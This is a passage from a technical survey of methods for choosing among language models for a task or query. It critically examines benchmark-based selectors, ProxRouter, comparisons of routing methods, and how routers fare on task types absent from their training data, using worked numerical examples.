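One could instead train all the candidates and predict, without labels, which will do best on the new data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods for doing this and found them weak on the kind of shift that Jiang and Teney study. On three datasets where the proportions of groups change, at most one method per dataset had a rank correlation above 0.7 with actual performance, and many had negative correlations. Ordinary models trained on CelebA, for example, confidently label blond men as not blond, so their confidence doesn't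 reveal these errors. These results strengthen the case for using what the training data show about the imbalance.

*MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates the related choice of which out-of-distribution detector to use for a given task. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) moves the decision into training. It notes that advanced methods require users to specify the type and level of uncertainty the model should withstand, and tries to learn the robustness mechanism instead.

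## Choosing a language model for a new task while allowing for the selector's errors

A company that wants a language model to sort customer complaints can pick from thousands of models, but it usually has no evidence of how well they would do on that task. The model with the best average score on published benchmarks may not be the best at sorting complaints. *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets* (Shnitzer, Ou and colleagues, 2023) proposed a selector that learns from the detailed records behind those averages and estimates how reliable its own predictions are on the new task.

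### Three scores from benchmark records

To compute a model's average, a benchmark's organisers run the model on every input and mark each answer. Shnitzer and colleagues use the individual marks to build one correctness predictor per model:

1. A sentence encoder turns every benchmark input into an embedding.
2. For an input from the new task, the predictor finds the five benchmark inputs with the most similar embeddings.
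3. Its estimate is the share of these five that the model answered correctly, so four out of five gives 0.8.

The selector applies the predictors to a batch of inputs from the new task, then chooses one model for the whole task. It doesn't need correct answers for the batch or have to run any language model before choosing. Shnitzer and colleagues compare three ways of scoring a model.

*S*<sub>1</sub> is the average of the estimates. It depends on calibration, which often fails on unfamiliar inputs. *S*<sub>2</sub> is the share of inputs with an estimate above 0.5, so it only requires each estimate to fall on the correct side of one half. *S*<sub>3</sub> also allows for estimates on the wrong side:

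*S*<sub>3</sub> = *S*<sub>2</sub> × *p* + (1 − *S*<sub>2</sub>) × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the predictor's accuracy on the new task, meaning how often it correctly predicts whether the model will be right. The formula assumes that the model is right on a share *p* of the inputs where the predictor forecasts success, and on a share 1 − *p* of those where it forecasts failure.

Suppose *S*<sub>2</sub> is 0.80 for model A and 0.65 for model B, but A's predictor has an accuracy of only 0.60 and B's has 0.90. Then

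- A scores 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.56
- B scores 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.62

so B overtakes A. The correction pulls every score towards one half, and pulls harder when the predictor is less reliable. With *p* = 1 it leaves *S*<sub>2</sub> unchanged, and with *p* = 0.5 the score is 0.5 whatever the predictions were.

On hard tasks, where the predictors forecast failure for most inputs, this can favor a model with a worse forecast because that forecast is less reliable. For example, if *S*<sub>2</sub> is 0.40 with *p* = 0.90 for one model and 0.30 with *p* = 0.60 for another, their scores are 0.42 and 0.46.

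The formula also assumes that the predictor is equally accurate when it forecasts success and when it forecasts failure. If it isn't, knowing *p* exactly is not enough to determine A's true accuracy. With *S*<sub>2</sub> = 0.80 and *p* = 0.60, that accuracy could be anywhere from 0.40, if all the errors are false forecasts of success, to 0.80, if the two kinds of error are equally common.

### Estimating the predictor's accuracy from distance

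Shnitzer and colleagues estimate *p* from the new task's distance to the benchmark data, since measuring *p* directly would require correct answers from the task. They compute the average cosine distance from each of the task's inputs to its 19 nearest benchmark inputs, then average these values over the task.

To learn how the predictors' accuracy depends on this distance, they hold out each benchmark dataset in turn, build the predictors from the others, and record the distance and each predictor's accuracy. They repeat this after moving some of the held-out dataset's inputs into the training data, which gives records at shorter distances. The 28 benchmark datasets yield 4,200 records per model.

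For a new task at distance *u*, the estimate of *p* is a weighted average of the recorded accuracies. A record at distance *u<sub>z</sub>* gets the weight

exp(−(*u* − *u<sub>z</sub>*)² / (2 × 0.09²))

so a record whose distance differs by 0.09 counts 61% as much as an exact match, and one that differs by 0.27 counts about 1% as much.

Like OOD-Chameleon, this method learns from shifts whose correct answers are known. But the 4,200 records come from only 28 datasets, and the method describes each task by a single number. If two new tasks are equally far from the benchmarks, a model's predictor gets the same *p* on both, even if its forecasts are good on one and useless on the other.

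### Falling back to the best single model

The version of the selector that uses *S*<sub>3</sub> falls back on the best single model unless the estimated chance that the top-scoring model will do better is above 0.6. Unlike SATzilla's backup solver, this fallback is used when the choice itself is uncertain.

The selector uses simulation to estimate the chance that the top-scoring model will beat the best single model. For each input, it draws a right or wrong answer for both models, using their predictions and values of *p*, and it counts how often the top-scoring model gets more answers right. In the example, suppose A is the best single model and the draws for the two models are independent. B then wins in about 70% of simulations with 40 inputs and in nearly all simulations with 1,000, so the selector switches to B in both cases.

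The simulation's weakness is that it treats the estimated *p* as exact. In Shnitzer and colleagues' main experiment, the estimates were off by 0.116 on average. If A's true *p* were 0.72 instead of 0.60, A would score 0.63 and B should not have replaced it. A larger batch lets B replace A with a smaller lead, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimate of *p* more accurate. With the example's values of *p*, B needs a lead of about 3.5 points with 40 inputs, but only about half a point with 1,000. The fallback therefore offers the least protection against errors in *p* when the user has many inputs.

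### The test on 29 held-out tasks

Shnitzer and colleagues used 29 datasets from HELM, a collection of language-model tests. The datasets included film reviews, legal questions and college chemistry. They held out each dataset in turn and used the other 28 to choose a model for it from a pool of 18 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the table, the oracle picks the best model for each task, not for each input.

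| Rule | Average accuracy | Tasks given to the best single model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*<sub>1</sub> | 66.2% | 17% | −0.31 |
| *S*<sub>2</sub> | 67.6% | 10% | −0.14 |
| Best single model (Llama 2 70B) | 68.8% | 100% | 0 |
| *S*<sub>3</sub>, estimated *p* | 69.4% | 48% | 0.07 |
| *S*<sub>3</sub>, true *p* | 73.5% | 22% | 0.55 |
| Oracle | 77.3% | 21% | 1 |

Selection with either of the simpler scores did worse than using Llama 2 70B for every task. The predictors were right only 59% of the time on average, not much better than a coin toss. *S*<sub>3</sub> beat Llama 2 70B by only 0.6 points on average. That adds up to about 17 points over 29 tasks, so one very good choice could account for the whole gain. The models it chose were smaller, though, averaging 50 billion parameters.

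Any rule that often reverts to a strong default would produce some of the improvement from *S*<sub>2</sub> to *S*<sub>3</sub>. If the selector had used *S*<sub>2</sub> but reverted to Llama 2 70B at random, often enough to choose it for 48% of the tasks, its expected accuracy would have been about 68.1%. *S*<sub>3</sub> did better, so the correction or the timing of the fallback must have helped, unless the difference was due to chance. Testing *S*<sub>2</sub> with the same kind of fallback would show how much the correction contributes.

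*S*<sub>3</sub> gained 4.7 points over the best single model with the true *p*, but only 0.6 with the estimated *p*. Both versions used the same weak predictors, so almost nine tenths of the available gain depended on knowing how far to trust each one. The distance-based estimates were not accurate enough for this, because their average error (0.116) was larger than the predictors' average margin over a coin toss (0.09).

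No user could obtain the 73.5% in practice, because measuring the true *p* requires the correct answers and every model's results on the new task. Anyone who had those could pick the best model directly and match the oracle. The true *p* can even reveal a model's accuracy. If a predictor forecasts success on every input, *S*<sub>2</sub> is 1 and *p* is the model's accuracy. The result shows how much a perfect estimate of *p* would help, but a good estimate may be as hard to get as the models' accuracies.

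Chance probably inflates the oracle's lead too, as it did with the randomised SAT solvers. Eleven of the 29 datasets have only 40 examples, so a model's measured accuracy on one of them has a standard error of about seven points.

### A few labelled examples from the new task

Shnitzer and colleagues also tested what happens when a user supplies some correct answers. They moved a share of the new task's examples, 50 at most, into the predictors' training data. Moving 5% of the examples (two for the smallest datasets) raised the predictors' average accuracy from 59% to 65%, and all three scores led to noticeably better model choices.

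With more labelled examples, *S*<sub>1</sub> performed better than *S*<sub>3</sub>. Shnitzer and colleagues explain that nearest-neighbour estimates are well calibrated on familiar data, so averaging them directly works well. The estimates of *p* improved less as examples were added. The correction is therefore useful mainly when the task is unfamiliar, and a user with enough labelled examples would do better without it.

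They then limited the pool to models with at most 13 billion parameters. With 4% of the new task's examples labelled (2 to 40), *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> matched Llama 2 70B, though the results varied a lot with which examples were chosen. The predictors need the models' marks on the labelled examples anyway, so a user could instead keep the model with the best marks. This would be close to guessing with two examples, but a serious competitor to the predictors with 50.

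Shnitzer and colleagues expect more benchmarks to help, because a new task would then be more likely to resemble one in the training data. In their results, the correlation between *S*<sub>3</sub> and the models' actual accuracies approached 1 at short distances and sometimes deteriorated at long ones. But they shortened the distances by adding examples from the new task itself, so the results are weaker evidence about adding other benchmarks, which might be close to the new task in wording but have different models that do best on them.

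### Choosing for each input on MixInstruct

The same predictors can choose a model for each input. Shnitzer and colleagues tried this on MixInstruct, a collection of instructions with 100,000 training examples, 5,000 test examples and answers from 11 models. They used only the simplest score, *S*<sub>1</sub>, because the test examples come from the same sources as the training examples. Here the score was the average quality of a model's answers to the ten nearest training inputs, rather than a count of correct answers.

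On BERTScore, which measures quality by comparing an answer's embeddings with those of a reference answer, the selector scored 74.75, the best single model 74.68 and the oracle 77.67. The selector therefore closed about 2% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. Even with familiar inputs and plenty of training data, similar wording was a weak predictor of which model would answer best.

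PairRanker, which compares the finished answers of all 11 models, scored only 72.97 on BERTScore. But on BARTScore it closed about half of the gap to the oracle, compared with 7% for the selector. The answers can evidently provide useful information that isn't in the question, but comparing them requires running every model.

The selector performed closer to the oracle on test inputs with nearer neighbours in the training data. This fits the idea that distance indicates how much to trust a prediction, though the models may also differ less on those inputs.

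### ProxRouter's use of distance

Selectors that rely on similar past queries can fail if they use too few of them. *Doing More with Less*, a survey of routing (Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, 2025), describes a router that picked the model that had done best on the single most similar training query, and it did worse than choosing at random. Using many past queries is safer, but the less similar ones can then outweigh the few that are relevant.

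*ProxRouter* (Patel, Jali and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing how much each piece of evidence counts. It modifies two kinds of router. Clustering routers use each model's average result in the nearest group of training queries, while nearest-neighbour routers average each model's results over the *k* nearest training queries with equal weights. Both then choose the model with the highest estimated accuracy minus *λ* times its estimated cost, where *λ* is the weight the user gives to cost.

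ProxRouter replaces these weights with

*w<sub>i</sub>* ∝ *c<sub>i</sub>* × exp(−*d<sub>i</sub>* / *τ*)

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the cosine distance from the new query to cluster or neighbour *i*. The factor *c<sub>i</sub>* represents how certain the evidence is. For a cluster, it is the number of queries divided by their average distance from the cluster's centre, so large, compact clusters count more. For neighbours, it is the same for all *k*. Patel and colleagues set 1/*τ* to 20, which means that a cluster 0.1 closer than another gets about 7.4 times the weight if the two are otherwise equal.

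For example, suppose one cluster has 100 queries and is at distance 0.30 from a new query, while an equally compact cluster has 300 queries and is at distance 0.35. The ordinary router would use only the nearer cluster, but ProxRouter gives the nearer cluster a weight of 0.48 and the farther one 0.52. If model A was right on 70% of the queries in the nearer cluster and 50% in the farther one, and model B on 65% and 75%, the ordinary router picks A. ProxRouter estimates 60% for A and 70% for B, so it picks B if their costs are equal.

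For a familiar query at distances 0.10 and 0.50 from two clusters, the nearer cluster gets 99.9% of the weight, so ProxRouter behaves like the ordinary router. It can therefore apply one rule to all queries without first detecting the unfamiliar ones.

If a query is equally far from every cluster, distance has no effect, and ProxRouter chooses the model with the best average over the training data, weighted by *c<sub>i</sub>*. This works like a gradual fallback to the best single model. But the weights depend only on differences in distance, so a query at distances of 0.80 and 0.85 from two clusters gets the same weights as one at 0.30 and 0.35, although the evidence is much less relevant to the farther query. Shnitzer and colleagues' estimate of *p* does use the absolute distance.

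Patel and colleagues justify the weights by assuming that a model's expected results on two queries differ by at most a constant *L* times the distance between them. The squared bias of the estimate is then at most

*L*² × (*w*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub>² + *w*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub>² + …)

Giving nearby observations more weight lowers this bound but makes the estimate noisier, because it relies on fewer observations. *τ* controls this trade-off. For a query far from all the training data, every distance is large, so no choice of weights makes the bound small.

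### ProxRouter on unfamiliar tasks

Patel and colleagues tested ProxRouter with 14 open models and ten datasets. They varied *λ* and scored each router by its average accuracy over the range of costs. The last column gives the score of an ordinary router whose training data also covered the unfamiliar tasks.

| Router | Unfamiliar tasks | Ordinary router | ProxRouter | Trained on these tasks too |
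|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | HellaSwag, MedQA | 70.7% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| Clustering | LogiQA, CommonsenseQA, Boolean expressions | 63.4% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Nearest-neighbour | GSM8K, SVAMP | 38.6% | 46.6% | 60.8% |

On familiar tasks, the clustering version's scores rose by 0.2 and 0.6 points, while the nearest-neighbour version's score fell by about half a point.

ProxRouter's largest gain is on the mathematical word problems of GSM8K and SVAMP, but Patel and colleagues left about 25 of these problems in the training data to see whether the router could use a few relevant examples, so this wasn't a true held-out test. When the router averages over 100 equally weighted neighbours, those 25 problems can make up at most a quarter of them. With 50 neighbours they can make up half, and the ordinary router's score rises to 44.5%, which cuts ProxRouter's lead from 8.1 points to 2.8. A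 user could therefore get most of this gain by averaging over fewer neighbours.

The clustering tests left the unfamiliar tasks out entirely. On HellaSwag and MedQA, ProxRouter's lead stayed near four points with 16, 32 or 64 clusters. On the other three tasks, the lead was only 0.6 points with 16 clusters.

These scores count cost savings as well as accuracy, so they do not show whether routing protects against a bad default model. The largest model in the pool, Llama 3.3 70B, was the most accurate on four of the five tasks in the clustering tests and second on the other, so someone who cared only about accuracy could have used it for all five. On GSM8K, however, Llama 3.3 70B solved only 41% of the problems when asked for just a final answer, while DeepSeek-Math, a model a tenth of its size, solved 77%. A hedge should prevent this kind of failure, but here the router had already seen some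 mathematical problems.

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, a later independent study, tested ProxRouter's clustering version on kinds of query absent from training and reports that it did better than the best single model on one collection and worse on another.

Patel and colleagues looked at why some unfamiliar tasks cause larger losses than others. They compared the five best models for each unfamiliar task with the five best for each familiar one, dividing the number of models the two lists share by the number that appear on at least one of them. Two lists that share three models have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43. The overlap was low for the mathematical tasks, where the ordinary router lost most, and higher for the others.

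One suggestion is to retrain the router when the overlap for new queries falls below a set level. This check is sensible because it measures whether the ranking of the models has changed, which distance between embeddings does not. But it requires running the models on some of the new queries and marking the answers, so a user who has only the queries cannot use it.

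## Language-model routers on familiar kinds of query

The simple selector that Shnitzer and colleagues tried on MixInstruct closed only 2% of the gap to the oracle, even though the queries were familiar. This was only one method on one collection, but later studies that compared many routers under the same conditions also found that most gained little over the best single model.

### How a router is built and scored

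A router learns from a table with one row per query and one column per model. Each cell records the cost of the model's answer and whether it was correct, or a score between 0 and 1 if the task gives partial credit. *RouterBench* (2024) provides such a table, much as ASlib does for solvers.

For a new query, the router takes three steps:

1. An encoder turns the query into an embedding.
2. A prediction rule estimates each model's chance of answering correctly. Besides the nearest-neighbour and clustering rules described above, this can be a trained classifier or a set of ratings based on which model wins when two are compared.
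3. The router picks the model with the highest utility, (1 − *λ*) × *p* − *λ* × *c*.

Here *p* is the estimated chance of a correct answer, and *c* is the model's price divided by that of the most expensive model for the query. The user sets *λ* between 0 and 1 according to how much price matters.

Suppose a large model has an estimated 0.90 chance of answering correctly, and a small model at a tenth of the price has a 0.80 chance. With *λ* = 0, the router picks the large model. With *λ* = 0.2, the large model's utility is 0.52 and the small model's is 0.62, so the router picks the small one. The choice switches at *λ* = 0.1. Someone who wants a hedge against wrong answers cares mainly about *λ* = 0, where only accuracy counts.

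### Twenty-one methods with nearly the same accuracy

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, using up to six encoders with each method. They built one of the benchmarks, Nine-by-30k, by running nine models on about 31,000 queries from 57 datasets. They gave every method the same training and test queries and chose its settings using separate validation queries. The table gives accuracies averaged over the encoders, with *λ* = 0.

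| Benchmark | Models | Nearest neighbours | Best method | Spread of the top five (points) | Oracle's lead over the best method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.39% | 80.39% | 0.04 | 11.30 |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.36% | 68.38% | 0.07 | 14.27 |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.16% | 67.51% | 0.52 | 30.46 |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.08% | 82.12% | 0.23 | 12.69 |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.78% | 86.85% | 0.21 | 11.05 |

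The top five methods were within 0.22 points of one another on average, and Lu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any of the leading methods they could compare. Nearest neighbours, one of the simplest methods, ranked in the top three on every benchmark. Even the best combinations of method and encoder scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The leading methods were just as close when price was also counted.

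These figures don't include the routers' gain over the best single model. Lu and colleagues report that the oracle beats that model by 11.4 to 37.2 points, depending on the benchmark. On RouterBench, two of the methods scored exactly 80.27% with several encoders, as they would if they always chose the same model. That score is 11.4 points below the oracle's, matching the smallest reported gap, so it is almost certainly the best single model's. Nearest neighbours would then have gained 0.12 points and closed about 1% of the gap. On EmbedLLM, which must be where the oracle leads by 37.2 points, the best method gained about 7 points and closed 18% of the gap.

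### Learning which models are strong on average

Lu and colleagues argue that routers learn how strong each model is on average, but little about which model will get a particular query right. They call this explanation a correctness-prediction bottleneck.

Their first evidence concerns hard queries, which they define as those that at most three models answer correctly in the four smaller pools, or at most 33 of the 112 in EmbedLLM. Hard queries make up 8.5% to 43% of a benchmark but account for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. On Nine-by-30k, the routers trail the oracle by 66 points on hard queries and by 7 on easier ones.

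Arithmetic partly explains this pattern. A random choice among nine models fails 78% of the time if two are right and 22% of the time if seven are. Any imperfect router will therefore make most of its errors on hard queries, whatever the cause of those errors.

The routers' choices are better evidence. They pick each model about as often on hard queries as on all queries, and they strongly favour the model with the best overall average, just as selectors for numerical optimisers favoured a dominant optimiser. But the correct answers to hard queries are spread much more evenly over the pool. On the hard queries of Nine-by-30k, nearest neighbours chose a correct model 34% of the time. A random choice would be correct at most 33% of the time, and that only if exactly three models were right on every query.

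The other methods didn't rank the models much better than nearest neighbours did. For every query, Lu and colleagues took each pair of models in which one was right and the other wrong, and counted how often a router gave the right one the higher estimate. On Nine-by-30k, nearest neighbours did so for 66.5% of pairs, and the best of 11 other routers did so for 66.7%. The comparison doesn't include a fixed ranking by average accuracy, which would show how much of the 66.5% comes from using the query.

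Routers with similar accuracy can make different choices. On CARROT/SPROUT, two routers could choose different models for as many as 70% of queries, yet their accuracies typically differed by about 0.3 points. In most disagreements, both chosen models were right or both were wrong. In the rest, the two routers chose the correct model about equally often.

### More data, larger encoders and fine-tuning

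To test whether routers do better with more training, Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set of Nine-by-30k from 23,027 queries to 302,371, keeping the same test queries. They also tried an encoder about three times as large, and fine-tuned the encoder together with the prediction rule instead of leaving it frozen. The table shows the average effect on eight routers.

| Change | Gain in accuracy (points) |
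|---|---|
| Larger encoder | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.42 |
| More data | 0.47 |
| More data and fine-tuning | 1.19 |
| All three | 1.24 |

With all three changes, the routers averaged 69.4%, still 13.3 points below the oracle. The nearest-neighbour method reached the same accuracy with the larger training set and encoder but without fine-tuning. The conditions were favourable because the added training queries came from the same datasets as the test queries.

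Lu and colleagues conclude that the query alone may not contain enough information, and suggest also giving the router part of a model's answer or the model's confidence after a first attempt. The MixInstruct results offer some support, since comparing finished answers closed about half of the gap on one quality measure. Using this information would also make routing more like a cascade.

Cascades have a mixed record. The survey by Varangot-Reille and colleagues describes FrugalGPT, a cascade in which a small model scores each answer. Its developers reported savings of 59% to 98% at an accuracy similar to that of large models such as GPT-4, but FrugalGPT has often done worse than alternatives in later comparisons. The survey also cites a finding that routing queries by a model's stated confidence worked, at best, about as well as sending them to a larger model at random.

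### How much of the oracle's lead is luck

Lucky answers can inflate an oracle's score, as they did with the randomised SAT solvers. Lu and colleagues checked for this by having each of the nine models answer each of the 5,000 test queries in Nine-by-30k ten times. They counted a model as correct on a query if most of its answers were correct. The oracle's score fell only from 0.827 to 0.817, so rare lucky answers explain little of its lead.

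However, a majority vote can also inflate the oracle, because it scores a model that is right six times in ten as though it were always right. In the earlier example of two copies of one model, each right 70% of the time, the oracle scored 91% with single answers. With ten answers per copy and ties counted as wrong, each copy's majority is right on about 85% of queries, and the oracle scores about 98%.

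The comparison with the routers is also incomplete. Lu and colleagues subtracted the best router's old score of 0.684 from the new oracle score without rescoring the router with the majority labels, so the gap under those labels could be larger or smaller than the 13.3 points they report. A fairer test would use five of the answers to pick the best model for each query, then score that model on the other five.

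Repeated sampling cannot remove guesses that a model makes consistently. If ten weak models each independently settle on an arbitrary answer to a question with four options, at least one will be right 94% of the time, and each will repeat its answer when asked again. Changing the order of the options might expose such guesses. The problem should be worst on EmbedLLM, which has 112 models, but the ten-sample check covered only Nine-by-30k.

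### Commercial routers and the best single model

In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten routers on two new pools of models. One pool has 20 small models of about seven billion parameters each, tested on 15 datasets, and the other has 13 leading models from 2025, tested on ten. They trained the trainable routers on 70% of the queries and tested on the rest, so the test queries were again of familiar kinds.

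GPT-5 was the best single model in the pool of leading models. The best routers exceeded its average accuracy by up to 4% in relative terms, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers did worse than GPT-5 alone. *RouterEval* (2025) had already found that most existing routers lagged well behind the best single model in most of its settings.

OpenRouter's router, the only commercial one in the comparison, had an average accuracy 24.7% below GPT-5's. It chooses from its own larger pool of models, which users cannot change. That pool includes GPT-5, so the router could in principle have matched GPT-5's accuracy by always choosing it. Li and colleagues counted a request as a wrong answer if it kept failing, and the router may also take price into account, so the result doesn't measure only how well it chooses models for accuracy. Even so, someone who wanted accuracy would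 have been better off with GPT-5.

OpenAI's GPT-5 product also includes a router, which Li and colleagues mention as an example of real-time routing in a widely used system but did not test. The GPT-5 in their pool was a single model with a fixed setting, so its results do not show how well OpenAI's router chooses.

### Task type as the main signal

In the pool of small models, the leading routers all performed close to an oracle that picks one model for each dataset. Li and colleagues infer that much of the gain from routing may come from recognising broad kinds of task, such as mathematics or code. Replacing the encoder with much weaker ones made no significant difference, which fits this explanation because even a weak encoder can tell a programming task from a medical question.

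Their results for the leading models support the same conclusion. GPT-5 averages 65.6% over the ten datasets, and using the best model for each dataset would give 68.8%, a relative gain of 4.9%. This is only slightly more than the best routers achieved. More than half of the gain comes from one set of software-engineering tasks, on which GPT-5 scored 15.8% and two other models each scored 34.6%. A router that learned only to send those tasks to one of the other two models would have achieved most of the gain.

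*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) measured this directly with 14 recent models and 294 questions. The questions cover seven types of task, including mathematics, coding and extracting data from documents, in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran every model on every question twice, with identical settings chosen to make the answers as repeatable as possible, but 5.4% of the results still changed between right and wrong. The main analysis therefore counts a model as correct on a question only if it was right both times.

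| Rule | Questions answered correctly, of 294 |
|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Opus 5) | 245 |
| Best model for each language | 248 |
| Best model for each task type | 266 |
| Best model for each task type and language | 268 |
| Oracle | 274 |

Choosing one model per task type recovers 21 of the 29 questions by which the oracle beats the best single model. Choosing by language as well recovers two more. Before scoring the models, Lee had planned to build a learned router only if the oracle's lead was at least five percentage points. The lead was almost ten, but Lee decided against a learned router because so little of it remained after choosing models by task type and language.

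These shares are probably too high, because Lee chose the best model for each task type on the same questions used to score the choice. Each type's 42 questions are only 14 different questions in three languages. With so few, the highest-scoring of the 14 models will often just have been lucky. The questions for each type also come from a single dataset, so the result cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the dataset's format.

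The best single model is uncertain too. Claude Opus 5 led by one question under the main scoring rule, but across ten reasonable ways of scoring, five different models came first or tied for first. A router's reported gain of a point or two may therefore depend on which model it is compared with.

Task type explains less on Nine-by-30k. When Lu and colleagues grouped its queries by kind of task, the best router was 6.5 points below the oracle on mathematics and 15.6 points below it on reading comprehension and question answering. About two thirds of the test queries are in the second group, so recognising the task can't help much in choosing a model for them. Lee's seven types are more evenly represented and very different from one another, which favours a rule based on type.

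If task type is most of what a router can use, a fixed table that assigns a model to each type may be enough for familiar queries. Lee adopted a table that produces slightly fewer correct answers in exchange for a lower cost. It got 262 questions right for $3.33, while Claude Opus 5 got 245 right for $7.69. Sending all coding questions to one cheap model reduced the cost to $0.51, with 259 correct. Such a table has no entry for a new type of task, so the user would have to add one or rely on a default model.

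## Language-model routers on kinds of query absent from training

A learned router has no evidence about a new type of task, but this is harder to notice than a missing table entry because the router still picks a model based on the most similar familiar queries. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (October 2026), Leonardo Torti, Emanuele Rimoldi and colleagues tested how well this works.

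### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

Torti and colleagues used two collections of recorded answers. RouterBench has 34,771 queries and 11 models, and SPROUT has 43,887 queries and 13 models. Each combines several existing benchmarks, which they call families. RouterBench's seven families include school mathematics problems (GSM8K), short programming tasks (MBPP) and multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU). SPROUT's six include harder mathematics (MATH) and a large set of general instructions (OpenHermes).

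They removed each family from the training data in turn, trained the routers on the others and tested them on the removed family. Their averages give every query the same weight, so two of the seven families make up 69% of the RouterBench result, and OpenHermes alone makes up 44% of the SPROUT result.

Torti and colleagues scored each answer by its utility, *r* − *λc*, where *r* is the answer's score between 0 and 1, *c* is its cost in dollars and *λ* is a penalty for cost. This *λ* is on a different scale from the one in the previous section. With *λ* = 100, a correct answer that costs a tenth of a cent has a utility of 0.9. They averaged utility over 13 penalties from 0 to 500. Only one of those penalties is zero, so the average mostly measures how well a router balances quality against price.

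The simplest router uses nearest neighbours, a method that few others beat on familiar queries. This version averages over 100 neighbours and finds them with a semantic encoder, trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. The baseline is the single model that does best on the training families, chosen separately for each penalty.

| Test | Nearest neighbours | Best single model |
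|---|---|---|
| RouterBench, familiar families | 0.7282 | 0.6994 |
| RouterBench, held-out families | 0.6615 | 0.6618 |
| SPROUT, familiar families | 0.8187 | 0.7868 |
| SPROUT, held-out families | 0.7529 | 0.7575 |

The router beats the baseline by about 0.03 on query families seen in training. On held-out families, it does no better than the baseline on RouterBench and slightly worse on SPROUT.

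The best single model also scores lower on held-out families, even though both tests use the same recorded answers, because the model that looks best on the other families may be too expensive or too weak for the missing one. A router therefore had more room to improve on the baseline here than on familiar queries, but it still did not improve on it.

### Neighbours that mislead

When the training data includes every family, 95.5% of a query's 100 nearest neighbours on RouterBench come from its own family, as do 97.3% on SPROUT. The router can therefore do well by learning which model suits each benchmark. Choosing the best model based only on the query's family scores 0.7212 on RouterBench, just 0.007 less than nearest neighbours.

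When a query's own family is missing from training, a single other family supplies, on average, 78.4% of its neighbours on RouterBench and 84.1% on SPROUT. Most of the evidence then comes from one benchmark, which the encoder has matched by topic or format rather than by how the models perform on it.

Torti and colleagues tested whether that benchmark was a good guide. For each held-out family and penalty, they predicted the models' results from each training family separately and noted which family best predicted the differences between models. On RouterBench, that family also supplied the most neighbours in 7 of 91 cases, while picking one of the six training families at random would match in about 15. On SPROUT, the two matched in 21 of 78 cases, against about 16 by chance. The cases are far from independent because the 13 penalties reuse the same few families, but these counts give little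 reason to think that similarity finds the most useful benchmark.

A word problem from GSM8K might be to work out how much a baker keeps if she sells 12 loaves at $3 each and spends $20 on flour. When GSM8K is held out, its queries' neighbours are mainly exam questions from MMLU. An exam question can be answered with one letter, which costs very little, while a word problem usually needs several lines of working. The table uses the baker's problem with *λ* = 50 and invented figures, and assumes that each model is equally accurate on both kinds of question.

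| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the neighbours | 85% | 65% |
| Cost per answer on the neighbours | $0.001 | $0.00005 |
| Estimated utility | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Cost on the word problem | $0.008 | $0.0004 |
| Expected utility on the word problem | 0.45 | 0.63 |

The router picks the large model because its estimated utility is higher, but the small model would have been better value. The neighbours gave a correct estimate of accuracy but not of cost. If cost didn't matter, the large model would have been the correct choice.

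Using similar queries also worsened the router's estimates of how well each model would answer. On both collections, these estimates had a larger squared error than each model's average over all training queries.

### Weighting whole families

One remedy that Torti and colleagues propose keeps the encoder but stops relying on individual neighbours. They call it Family Adaptation. It trains a classifier to recognise which training family a query comes from. A query from a new family belongs to none of them, but the classifier still gives each one a probability, and the router uses these as weights:

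estimated utility of model *m* on query *x* = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *p*(*f* | *x*) × (*r<sub>fm</sub>* − *λc<sub>fm</sub>*)

Here *p*(*f* | *x*) is the probability of family *f*, and *r<sub>fm</sub>* and *c<sub>fm</sub>* are model *m*'s average score and cost on that family. The next table gives an invented example for one penalty.

| Training family | Probability | Utility of model A | Utility of model B |
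|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Programming | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Conversation | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Weighted average | | 0.610 | 0.625 |

A router that used only the exam questions would pick A. Family Adaptation picks B, because the other two families together have half the weight and B does much better on them.

With the same semantic encoder, Family Adaptation scored 0.7006 on RouterBench's held-out families, against 0.6615 for nearest neighbours. The gain on SPROUT was smaller (0.7603 against 0.7529). On familiar families, the method is slightly worse than nearest neighbours (0.7211 against 0.7282 on RouterBench) because it ignores differences between queries within a family, but this loss is small compared with the improvement on unfamiliar families.

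The idea comes from the multiple-source theory of Mansour and colleagues, but their guarantee doesn't apply because a held-out family is not a mixture of the others. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing a model for each query. The classifier's training weights every family equally, whereas large families dominate a baseline that averages over queries. A useful control would be the single model with the best average when every training family counts equally. If it did almost as well as the classifier, the gain would come from choosing a better default model rather than from routing.

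### A hidden state instead of a semantic embedding

The other remedy changes the features. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or word fragment. Torti and colleagues ran each query through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, up to layer 21 of 28, and used the hidden state of the last word fragment as the embedding. The model doesn't generate an answer, but this hidden state may reflect what kind of answer the query needs, because the model has processed the whole prompt and would start its answer next.

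They kept the queries, models and routing rules the same and changed only the embedding. The table gives mean utility on held-out families.

| Router | RouterBench, semantic | RouterBench, hidden state | SPROUT, semantic | SPROUT, hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.6615 | 0.7007 | 0.7529 | 0.7731 |
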